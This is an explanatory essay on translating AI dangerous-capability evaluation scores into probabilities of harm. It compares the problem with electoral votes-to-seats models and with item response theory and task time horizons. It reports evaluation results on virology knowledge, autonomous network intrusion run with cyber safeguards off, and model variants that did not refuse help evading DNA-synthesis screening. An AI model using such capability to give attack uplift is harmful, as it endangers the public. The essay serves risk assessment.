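# Translating AI capability evaluation scores into probabilities of real-world harm

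## What capability evaluations measure and what a risk estimate must state

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluations discussed here use tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting laboratory work with a virus. AI developers, outside testers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them before a model is released. The results are reported as scores, such as the share of questions answered correctly, the number of successful attempts, or a rating from a panel of experts. Companies and regulators use these scores to help decide which safeguards a model needs.

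People who use capability scores mostly want to know how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster, which a score doesn't measure. Risk has a fairly settled meaning in safety engineering. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace it to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A common international safety standard likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity. A test score gives neither, so Touzet and colleagues treat it as an input to a risk model, never as the output. There is no agreed way to build that model. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what those methods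 are.

### Four kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of capability evaluation is the question set, a type of benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a hard question set about problems that come up in virology laboratories, often with images. Its writers tried to choose questions that nobody could look up. Expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions from their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts OpenAI's flagship model at about 61%. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, leaves out questions the model refused, so the score measures what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

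Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. They found that a model with low scores probably adds little risk, but one with high scores may or may not add a lot, because the tests leave out manual laboratory skill and access to equipment. Most of the public question sets had also saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

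Agent tasks come closer to real work because the model gets tools and a goal and has to carry out a long series of steps by itself. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one such task, a simulated network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 runs out of 12. This does not establish a true success rate of 100%, since a model with a true rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The conditions also favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that its cyber safeguards were off, that no security team was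 watching, and that a setup error gave it a head start.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a harmful scenario and judge how much it helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the sort a world-leading expert might have). The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Among the chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

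Ratings of this kind are opinions about uplift, the improvement that access to an AI system makes to what a person or group can do. Another exercise in Anthropic's card also collected opinions about uplift, this time from biologists who worked with the model on defending a crop against an engineered pathogen. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they were not asked to try it without the model.

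An uplift trial makes that comparison by giving the same tasks to people with AI access and people without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers a virology trial, and *Section 2*, an online digest of the card, gives the results. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mean scores ran from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for what the digest labels "agentic" Mythos Preview. If that label means the model worked alone, 0.68 is an agent-task score, and the difference between it and 0.27 is not uplift.

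The units in these trials can also be unclear. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk in a 2025 trial at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale's range.

### What a complete estimate contains

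Aviation regulators state acceptable risk as a number that engineers can check a design against. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They aim to state AI risk in a similarly quantitative way, with claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y" in damage from cyberattacks in a year.

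A complete risk estimate specifies an event, its severity, the period covered, who has access to the system and which safeguards are in place. It also gives a probability with a range of uncertainty. Access and safeguards are the easiest parts to forget because neither appears in a capability score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones. The two have the same underlying capability but may pose different risks. Variants of one product can also differ in safeguards despite similar capability scores. The four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra on SecureBio's VCT chart all scored between about 59% and 62%. Yet on a separate test of requests for help in evading DNA-synthesis screening,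 one variant refused nothing, another refused about 2% of requests, and those with full production safeguards refused everything.

Published conclusions rarely contain all of these parts. Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with its safeguards in place, to be "low, but still not negligible". The card describes the safeguards and the kind of person the judgement covers, someone with a basic technical background. But the judgement includes no probability or time period, so a reader who takes "low" to mean one in a thousand per year and another who takes it to mean one in a million can both agree with it. Murray and colleagues object to verbal estimates because hardly any outcome could prove them wrong. A reviewer can later check a numerical forecast, such as a tenfold rise in damage, against the record.

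The step from score to verdict can be just as hard to follow. In a later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but says Anthropic should state what higher score would have changed it.

### Baseline, marginal and total risk

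People broke into networks before language models existed, so some risk would exist without the AI system. This is the baseline risk. The risk the system adds is the marginal risk, and the total risk is the sum of the two. Murray and colleagues first estimate the baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how AI changes it.

An estimate of marginal risk can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a new model gives attackers exactly the help they already get from an older one. Its marginal risk may be large compared with a world without AI, but it is close to zero compared with the world on the day before its release. Both figures can be correct, because the first measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger and the second measures how much this release adds to it.

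To put numbers on any of this, Murray and colleagues divide risk into four factors:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Splitting a disaster into parts that people can estimate is an old idea, which Jackson and colleagues trace to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a standard method in computer security, makes a similar split into the frequency of threats, vulnerability to them and the size of the loss.

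To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose 200 groups each attempt a certain computer crime 5 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The baseline is then 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of harm a year. If an AI system raises the success rate to 3%, total harm rises to $30 million, so the marginal risk is $10 million. If the system also makes the crime easy enough to attract another 100 groups, there are 1,500 attempts and 45 successes, and the marginal risk is $25 million. The extra groups would add only $10 million if the success rate stayed at 2%. Because the factors multiply, the two changes together add more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

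The formula gives an average amount of harm, not a probability. For rare events, the expected number of successful attacks is close to the probability of at least one. If attacks are independent and 0.02 successes are expected per year, that probability is about 2%. If 20 are expected per year, at least one is practically certain, and it is more useful to estimate the probability that the damage exceeds a given amount.

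Of the four factors, a capability evaluation mainly informs one.

| Factor | What an evaluation contributes |
|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nothing about how many people want to cause the harm |
| Attempts per actor | Nothing from the score; the time and cost of a test run give a hint |
| Chance of success | Evidence on some of the steps, under test conditions |
| Harm per success | Very little; it depends mostly on the target and the response |

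Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. An attacker who can try again for $50 may try many times, but a score of 12 out of 12 does not reflect that price.

The evidence about an attack's chance of success has gaps. A simulation without defenders cannot show how often defenders would stop the attack, and a written virology test cannot show whether someone can do the lab work. Touzet and colleagues add that analyses of capability alone often miss how attackers behave and which targets they choose. The risk could therefore rise while a model's score stays the same, simply because more people have taken up the crime.

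### The linear mapping

Hold the other factors still for a moment and suppose that only the score changes. The function that gives the probability of harm, or the expected harm, for each possible score is the score-to-risk curve. The simplest candidate is a straight line:

risk = a + b × score

In this linear mapping, *a* is the risk at a score of zero and *b* is the risk that each extra point adds. Few people write the mapping down, but anyone who assumes that three more points add the same small amount of risk anywhere on the scale is relying on it.

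A stronger claim is that risk is proportional to the score, so that twice the score means twice the risk. This requires *a* to be zero. If the baseline is $20 million, as before, and each point adds $250,000, a model that scores 30 brings total risk to $27.5 million and a model that scores 60 brings it to $35 million. Doubling the score therefore raises total risk by 27%. Marginal risk, the part the model adds, does double, from $7.5 million to $15 million, so it can be proportional to the score even when total risk is not. Proportionality can also fail for marginal risk, because a model with no relevant ability can still score points on a multiple-choice test by guessing, and those points add no risk.

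A linear mapping from score to risk can be reasonable over a short enough range, where any smooth curve is close to a straight line. But it converts every difference in score into a difference in risk, and some differences come from the test itself. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences too small to mean anything, but a linear mapping would rate Opus 5 as riskier before the update and Mythos 5 as riskier after it.

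Once a model has won 12 runs out of 12, no later model can score higher on that test, so a straight line from score to risk implies that no later model can add any risk. Expert ratings from 0 to 4 rank the descriptions, but the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 3 to 4.

Even if a test measured capability perfectly, harm may not rise in proportion to the score, for three reasons. First, extra ability may change nothing until it is enough for someone to complete a task they would otherwise fail. Second, when an attack needs every step to succeed, help with one step adds little while another remains nearly impossible. Third, total harm adds up many people and many attempts, so how it changes with the score depends on how much those people differ in ability and whether they tend to succeed and fail together.

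## How votes turn into seats

Elections are the best-studied case of a total that adds up many separate pass-or-fail contests, with more than a century of results to test models against. Under first past the post, the system Britain uses for its House of Commons, each constituency elects the candidate with the most votes, and a party that comes a close second gets nothing. A party's national vote can rise smoothly, but the rise produces seats only where it moves a candidate into first place. Harm from AI could depend on capability scores in a similar way if extra ability matters mainly to people who were just short of being able to cause harm.

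### The cube rule

James Parker Smith, a barrister and former MP, set out the first formula for converting votes into seats in evidence to a British royal commission in 1910, but never published it. According to Nuffield College's *Cube rule*, David Butler, then a research student at the college, came across the formula about 40 years later and found that it worked surprisingly well for the elections of 1931, 1935 and 1945.

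The rule is for two parties. Write V for one party's share of the votes and S for its share of the seats:

S/(1−S) = (V/(1−V))³

V/(1−V) is the ratio of the party's votes to its opponent's, and S/(1−S) is the same ratio for seats. If a party wins by 52% to 48%, its vote ratio is 52/48, or about 1.083. The cube of that is about 1.271, so the party wins about 1.271 seats for each seat its opponent wins. This gives it 1.271/2.271 of the seats, or about 56%, which turns a 4-point lead in votes into a 12-point lead in seats.

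Differentiating the formula gives its slope at any vote share, 3 × S(1−S)/(V(1−V)). The slope is how many percentage points of seats a party gains for one more percentage point of votes. Political scientists call it responsiveness, or the swing ratio.

| Votes | Seats | Points of seats per extra point of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| 35% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 77% | 2.2 |
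| 80% | 98.5% | 0.3 |

An extra point of votes is worth about ten times as much to a party at 50% as to a party at 20%.

In *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two-Party Systems*, Tufte (1973) tested the rule on 132 elections in three countries and three US states. It held in only one of his seven tests, Britain between 1945 and 1970, and even there a straight line with a slope of 2.83 fitted the results just as well. The line works because parties in a two-party system almost always get between 35% and 65% of the vote, and the curve doesn't bend much over that range. Outside that range, the line soon gives impossible results, such as about −7% of the seats for a party with 30% of the vote. A linear mapping from score to risk could go wrong in the same way for a model that scores far above any previous model.

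### Where the slope comes from

In 1950 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Alan Stuart explained the shape of the curve. They pictured the constituencies in a row from the safest Conservative seat to the safest Labour one, with a cursor that moves along the row as national opinion changes, as Maloney, Pearson and Pickering describe in *Behind the Cube Rule*. The curve's slope depends on how many constituencies the cursor passes for each point of change in the national vote.

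To derive it, suppose that party A's vote share varies between constituencies along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The curve's center is the party's national share, V, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is σ. The party wins every constituency where its share is above 50%, so

S = Φ((V − 0.5)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations from the center.

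Now let the party gain a small amount, d, in every constituency alike (a uniform swing). The whole bell slides to the right by d. The seats that change hands are the ones where the party was less than d short of 50%, and their share of all seats is d times the height of the bell at the 50% line. So the slope of the votes-to-seats curve is simply that height:

slope = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(V − 0.5)²/(2σ²))

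When the parties are level nationally, V is 0.5 and the exponential term equals 1, so the slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or roughly 0.4/σ. For a slope of 3, σ must be 0.133, a spread of about 13 percentage points. Matching the whole cube curve, not just its middle, requires a spread of 13.7 points. *So What Went Wrong with the Electoral System?* (Curtice, 2010) reports this figure from Kendall and Stuart.

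Halving the spread of a party's vote share across constituencies doubles the slope of its seat share against its vote share. If all constituencies were alike, a party with 50.1% of the vote would win every seat. At the other extreme, Tufte imagines a parliament in which every voter is a constituency of one. Each party's share of seats then equals its share of votes, so the slope is 1.

The bell curve explains why the slope is steepest in a close election, but it doesn't explain the number three. Maloney and colleagues point out that Kendall and Stuart gave no reason for the spread they found among British constituencies. By Curtice's measure, that spread widened from 13.5 points in 1955 to 22.2 in 2010, as the Conservatives grew stronger in the south and the countryside and Labour grew stronger in Scotland, the north and the cities.

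He also counts marginal seats, which he defines as those where the Conservatives would take 45% to 55% of the two-party vote if the two parties tied nationally. Such seats fell from 27% of the total in 1955 to 15% in 2010. Dividing these percentages by the band's width of 10 points gives a direct estimate of the slope, about 2.7 in 1955 and 1.5 in 2010. The bell-curve formula gives 3.0 and 1.8. Its 2010 figure is too high because the real distribution was by then much flatter in the middle than a bell curve. In 2010, an analyst who saw only the national totals and assumed the cube rule would have expected a small swing to have twice its true effect.

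### Responsiveness and bias

The cube rule treats both parties alike, so each gets half the seats for half the votes. Real systems often favor one side. King and Browning, in *Democratic Representation and Partisan Bias in Congressional Elections*, therefore generalize the rule with two adjustable numbers:

S/(1−S) = β × (V/(1−V))^ρ

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log(S/(1−S)) = log β + ρ × log(V/(1−V))

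Here ρ sets the responsiveness. A value of 1 gives proportional representation, 3 gives the cube rule, and an infinite value gives the larger party every seat. The bias is β, which is 1 in a fair system and greater than 1 in one that favors the party whose votes V measures. With ρ at 3 and no bias, a party with 60% of the votes wins 77% of the seats. It wins 55% if log β is −1 and 90% if log β is +1.

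People easily confuse bias with slope. Tufte compares two New Jersey results that a scholar of apportionment had treated alike as gross imbalances. In 1966 the Democrats won nine of the state's 15 seats in Congress with fewer votes than the Republicans. In 1967 the Republicans won two thirds of the seats in each house of the state legislature with a modest lead in votes. Tufte estimates that in elections around that time, the congressional districts had a bias of 7 points and a low slope of 1.6. The state assembly had almost no bias and a slope of 3.6, so the same lead would have given the Democrats about as large a share of its seats.

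One election result is not enough to estimate both ρ and β. In King and Browning's example, a party wins 75% of the seats with 55% of the votes. An unbiased system produces this result if ρ is about 5.5, and so does a system with ρ at 1 if β is about 2.5. But if the party falls to 45% of the votes, it wins 25% of the seats in the first system and 67% in the second. Similarly, it would be hard to predict the harm at other evaluation scores from the harm at a single score.

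Estimates of the exponent vary widely. Tufte's range from 1.33 for New York's legislature to 2.88 for Britain. Maloney and colleagues mostly find values between 2 and 3 in the six countries they examine, with Britain's falling from 2.46 to 2.09 after the 1970s. When King and Browning fitted each US state separately, they found clusters near 1, 6 and 10. They also found that leaving out bias distorts the estimated exponent, more often upward than downward.

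The number of close contests explains much of this variation. Brady and Grofman, in *Modeling the determinants of swing ratio and bias*, note that even a large change in votes doesn't change who holds a very safe seat. Politicians can make seats safe on purpose. Tufte estimates a slope of only 0.7 for the US House elections of 1966 to 1970, and he partly blames incumbents who helped redraw their own districts. In Michigan in 1970, no Republican won with less than 56% of the vote, and no Democrat with less than 70%. The slope also depends on how evenly opinion moves across districts. Local swings varied around the national average by 1.8 points in Britain and 5.4 in the United States, which Tufte gives as one reason for Britain's steeper slope.

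Taagepera (1986), in *Reformulating the Cube Law for Proportional Representation Elections*, tried to predict the exponent without using election results. His formula is the logarithm of the number of voters divided by the logarithm of the number of districts. It is correct at both extremes, giving 1 when every voter is a district and infinity when there is only one district. For Britain it gives 2.6. But the derivation assumes that like-minded voters cluster to the same degree at every scale, from the whole country down to a street, and Maloney and colleagues argue that this assumption leads to the square root of Taagepera's formula. That would be 1.63 for Britain, which is well below the exponent they measured and a worse fit than 2.6.

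Taagepera's formula also has trouble explaining change over time. Grofman, Brunell and Campagna find that the slope in the US Electoral College, which chooses the president, rose from about 3 in the early twentieth century to between 5 and 8 in 1976–1992. The numbers of voters and states changed far too little for the formula to account for that rise.

### Britain in 2024

All of these two-party models set the winning threshold at 50% of the vote. In the British general election of July 2024, 554 of the 650 winners got less than half the vote in their constituency, according to *A System Out of Step* (2024), a report by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns to replace first past the post. The effective number of parties in Great Britain, which gives larger parties more weight, rose from 3.1 in 2019 to 4.5 in 2024, according to *The Political Quarterly*.

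Reform UK won 14.3% of the votes and 5 seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 12.2% and 72 seats, according to ElectionGuide's (2024) national totals. Under the many-party form of the cube rule, the ratio of any two parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes. Reform should therefore have won about eight seats for every five Liberal Democrat seats, but it won about one for every 14. No other positive exponent would fix this, because any positive exponent gives more seats to the party with more votes.

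The difference comes from where each party's votes were. Reform's support was thin but widespread, and first past the post rewards parties that concentrate their vote, as the University of Aberdeen's *2024 UK election results* explains. According to the Electoral Reform Society, more than 90% of Reform's votes went to losing candidates. Tactical voting also helped the Liberal Democrats. *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, by Miori and Green, describes how left-leaning voters who thought their local race was close backed whichever of Labour or the Liberal Democrats was competing with the Conservatives there.

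The same effect had once hurt the Liberal Democrats. In 1983 their predecessor, the Alliance, won a quarter of the vote but only 4% of the seats. Its support was very even, with a spread of 7.3 points between constituencies. By 2010 the party had slightly fewer votes, a spread of between 10 and 11 points, and 9% of the seats. Curtice attributes the improvement to the more uneven vote.

A wider spread flattened the curve for Labour and the Conservatives because they were close to the line on average. For a party far below the line, as the Alliance was, a wider spread brings more seats. Suppose a party averages 25% and needs 40% to win a seat. On a bell curve, a spread of 7.3 points puts 2% of constituencies over the line, and a spread of 11 puts nearly 9% over. When the average is well below the threshold for success, nearly all the successes are unusual cases, and the average is a poor guide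 to how many there are.

The vote share a party needs to win a seat can change between elections, as it did for Labour in 2024. Miori and Green report that the party went from 202 seats to 411 while its national vote share rose by only 1.6 points, from 32.1% to 33.7%. Reform had taken votes from the Conservatives, so Labour could win seats with a smaller share of the vote, and in a few places it gained a seat with a smaller share than it had lost with in 2019. The Electoral Reform Society notes that in 2015 Labour's national share rose by almost as much, 1.5 points, but the party lost 26 seats. Linzer (2012) deals with many-party elections by estimating a separate swing ratio for each party from its results in individual districts.

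Reform may since have reached the steep part of its votes-to-seats curve. In 2024 its vote share was 12.3 points higher than that of its predecessor, the Brexit Party, but it won only five seats. A 2025 YouGov projection, which the Electoral Reform Society cites in a later foreword, gave Reform 26% of the votes and nearly 42% of the seats. If that is right, Reform's first 14 points of support brought it less than 1% of the seats in the Commons, and the next 12 would bring it about 40%.

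### The comparison with AI risk

The parts of an election can represent the parts of a simple threshold model of AI risk. This is only a modelling comparison, which the political scientists did not intend.

| Election | AI risk |
|---|---|
| National vote share | Evaluation score |
| Constituency | A task, or a person who might attempt an attack |
| Winning line | Capability needed to succeed |
| Marginal seats | Tasks or people close to the line |
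| Share of seats | Share of tasks or people that succeed |
| Responsiveness | Slope of the score-to-risk curve |
| Bias | A shift of the whole curve, for example through safeguards |

On this model, a three-point rise in a score matters a great deal if many would-be attackers are just short of what they need, but very little if most are far short of it or already have it. An analyst cannot determine which is the case from the score alone, just as no one could have worked out from Labour's 33.7% of the vote alone that it would win 411 seats. Risk can also rise while the score stays the same, if weaker defenses reduce what attackers need.

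The match is loosest in the first row. A party's national share is the turnout-weighted average of its constituency shares. An evaluation score comes from a separate test, usually of the model by itself, rather than from averaging what potential attackers can do, so someone has to work out how points on that test translate into help for a person. The ends of the curve also differ. King and Browning's formula gives a party no seats if it wins no votes and every seat if it wins all of them. When a model scores zero, the baseline risk remains, and a perfect score does not make a disaster certain.

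The comparison also fails if a constituency stands for one step of an attack. A party that loses one constituency in ten still has 90% of the seats, but an attacker who fails at one necessary step fails at the whole attack. If someone has a 90% chance of completing each of ten necessary steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a 50% chance at each step, it is about one in a thousand. A constituency can still stand for a whole task or a whole person.

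Attackers and defenders also adapt, as parties do in elections. *The Swing Ratio and Game Theory* (Sankoff and Mellos, 1972) models two parties that divide their resources among many contests, each won by the party that commits more to it. If a party's share of resources equals its share of votes, strategy alone produces a slope of about 2. But parties compete under fixed rules and cannot swap their constituencies for easier ones during the campaign. An attacker can look for the weakest target, and a defender who expects a new model can strengthen the likely targets first. Both moves change how many cases lie near the line, so a slope estimated before a model's release may no longer hold a few months later.

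The hardest difference to get around is the lack of data, because for AI-enabled catastrophes there isn't even a short series of scores and outcomes to fit. Elections recur, but King and Browning still want numerous results over at least a decade before they would be confident about one state's bias and responsiveness. Short records can mislead badly. Tufte fitted a line to the US House elections of 1924, 1926 and 1928, when the Democratic vote hardly moved from 42%, and got a slope of −5.75, which implies that the party lost seats as it gained votes.

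Election analysts have another method, which needs only one election. They add a percentage point to one party's vote share in every constituency and count the seats that change hands. Tufte did this for the 1968 US House elections and found that one more point would have brought the Democrats four more seats, and two more points would have brought them nine. To do the same for AI risk, an analyst would need to know how far particular tasks and people are from the point where the outcome changes, and how far a given rise in score would move them.

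## From a test score to the chance of completing one task

Psychologists who design school and aptitude tests have long used item response theory, which puts each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. It estimates both from the record of who answered which questions correctly. Researchers now apply it to AI models.

### Ability minus difficulty

In its basic form, the chance p that a model with ability θ solves an item with difficulty b is

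p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

This is the logistic curve, and k sets how steep it is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When k is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, p/(1−p), by about 2.7. Multiple-choice tests need one more term to account for guessing.

Sun, Yu and colleagues use this formula to estimate the difficulty of questions in 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026). A question's failure rate alone is not enough, because a question that only weak models fail is easier than one that strong models also fail. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts at each question. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "ability" in this sense means only performance on one benchmark under one test procedure,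 and that difficulty estimates from a few dozen models are much rougher than those from thousands of human test-takers.

Differentiating the formula gives the slope of the curve, k × p × (1−p). The slope has the same form in the cube rule for elections, where k is 3 and the logarithm of the vote ratio replaces ability. The table shows how a gain of 0.4 units of ability changes p when k is 1.

| Chance before | Slope | Chance after |
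|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 93% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.3% |

The same gain in test score raises the chance of success by ten percentage points in the middle of the range and by less than one at either end. If the other factors in annual harm stay the same, a rise from 1% to 1.5% increases the harm by half, while a rise from 50% to 60% increases it by a fifth. Over 1,000 attempts, the first rise adds 5 successes and the second adds 100. Which rise is worse depends on the number of attempts and how much harm each success causes.

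The same formula converts a benchmark score into the chance of completing a different task. Suppose all the questions in a benchmark are equally hard, and an attack requires a harder task on which any model's odds of success are one twentieth of its odds on a benchmark question.

| Benchmark score | Chance on the harder task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 55% | 6% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% |

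A five-point increase in score raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point for a model scoring 50% and by about 18 points for a model scoring 90%. A linear mapping would predict the same increase for both. If the attack needed something easier than the benchmark questions, the pattern would reverse, and most of the increase in danger would occur while scores were still low.

### Dose-response curves and hard steps

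Toxicologists work with very similar curves. They give groups of animals different doses of a substance and record what share of each group responds. Plotted against the logarithm of the dose, the shares usually form an S, which toxicologists summarize by the dose that affects half the animals, the ED50. A common formula for the S is the Hill equation:

p/(1−p) = (dose/ED50)^n

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the logistic curve above, where ability is the logarithm of the dose, difficulty is the logarithm of the ED50, and steepness is n.

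One traditional explanation for the S-shaped dose-response curve is that each animal has its own tolerance, and responds to doses above it but not to doses below it. The group's curve is smooth only because tolerances differ. A smooth benchmark curve can arise in the same way. If a model solves half of a set of similar tasks, it may have a 50% chance of solving each one, or it may always solve one half and never the other.

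There is some evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had been a fair coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. So most of these tasks look more like hard steps, although a task with a true success rate of 90% would also produce six successes in six runs about half the time.

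As models become more capable, their success rate on a task may rise gradually or jump from never to always between one model and the next. To find out which, an evaluator needs to run models of closely spaced ability many times on the same task. If the rise is gradual, some models will succeed 20% or 60% of the time. This matters when an attacker can try again, because retrying helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

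The bottom of the curve is much harder to estimate. A bell-curve formula like the one for constituencies, scaled to match the logistic's slope in the middle, always stays within two percentage points of it. Yet where the logistic gives a 1% chance of success, the bell curve gives 0.2%. An evaluator would need several hundred runs to tell those two rates apart, and the risk estimates would differ by a factor of five. Toxicologists have the same problem at low doses, where few animals respond and the estimate depends largely on the choice of formula.

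### Two models with the same score

Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest, and an attack depends on a skill that only task 33 tests. Model A solves tasks 1 to 20. Model B solves 14 of those and six harder ones, including task 33. Both models score 50%, but only Model B has shown the skill the attack needs.

Basic item response theory doesn't distinguish the two models either. When every task has the same steepness, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many tasks it solves. If k is 1 and the difficulties run evenly from −3.9 to 3.9, both models get an ability of 0. Task 33 has a difficulty of 2.5, so the formula gives each model about an 8% chance of solving it.

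Model B's record on the task itself is better evidence than this 8% estimate. If the chance of success were 8%, one pass might be luck, but six passes out of six would be close to impossible and would mean that Model B has a skill that a single ability figure misses. Relatedly, Murray and colleagues warn that one benchmark may reflect several capabilities at once. More elaborate versions of the theory allow several abilities per model, or a different steepness for each task, but they need more data to fit.

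Real results can be just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help. They complete 79% of training-run checks but only a quarter of complex coding jobs for inference (running a trained model). As an estimate of the chance of success, 46% would be far too low for the checks and far too high for the coding jobs.

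Two models with similar scores on an overall index can also perform differently on real work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

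The mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark also affects comparisons between models. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two models do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones, so a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions shows a near tie. They prove that this kind of error is at most the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the mix of interest, multiplied by how sharply the gap between the models can change with difficulty. When there is no better information about which mix matters, they suggest an even spread of difficulty as the default. Ten of their 25 benchmarks differed from an even spread by an average distance of at least a tenth of the scale.

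### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure replaces the abstract difficulty scale with time. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's successes and failures, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α is the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. In toxicology terms, task length is the dose, failure is the response, and the time horizon is the ED50.

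Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. These two points determine the whole curve, and extending it gives the last two rows of the table.

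| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If GPT-5's ratio also held for the best models of November 2026, their 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

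On GPT-5's curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on tasks of a given length by about 1.8. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes nearly eight doublings, or a little over two years at the November pace. So even if the horizon grows exponentially, the average success rate on, say, 40-hour tasks rises fairly gradually. The success rate on a particular 40-hour task may still jump from 0% to 100% from one model release to the next.

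One criticism of METR's figures is based on that difference between the average and the particular task. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from success on a random task of that length. Some short tasks are very hard, which flattens the curve for the random task and lowers its 80% horizon. The post argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

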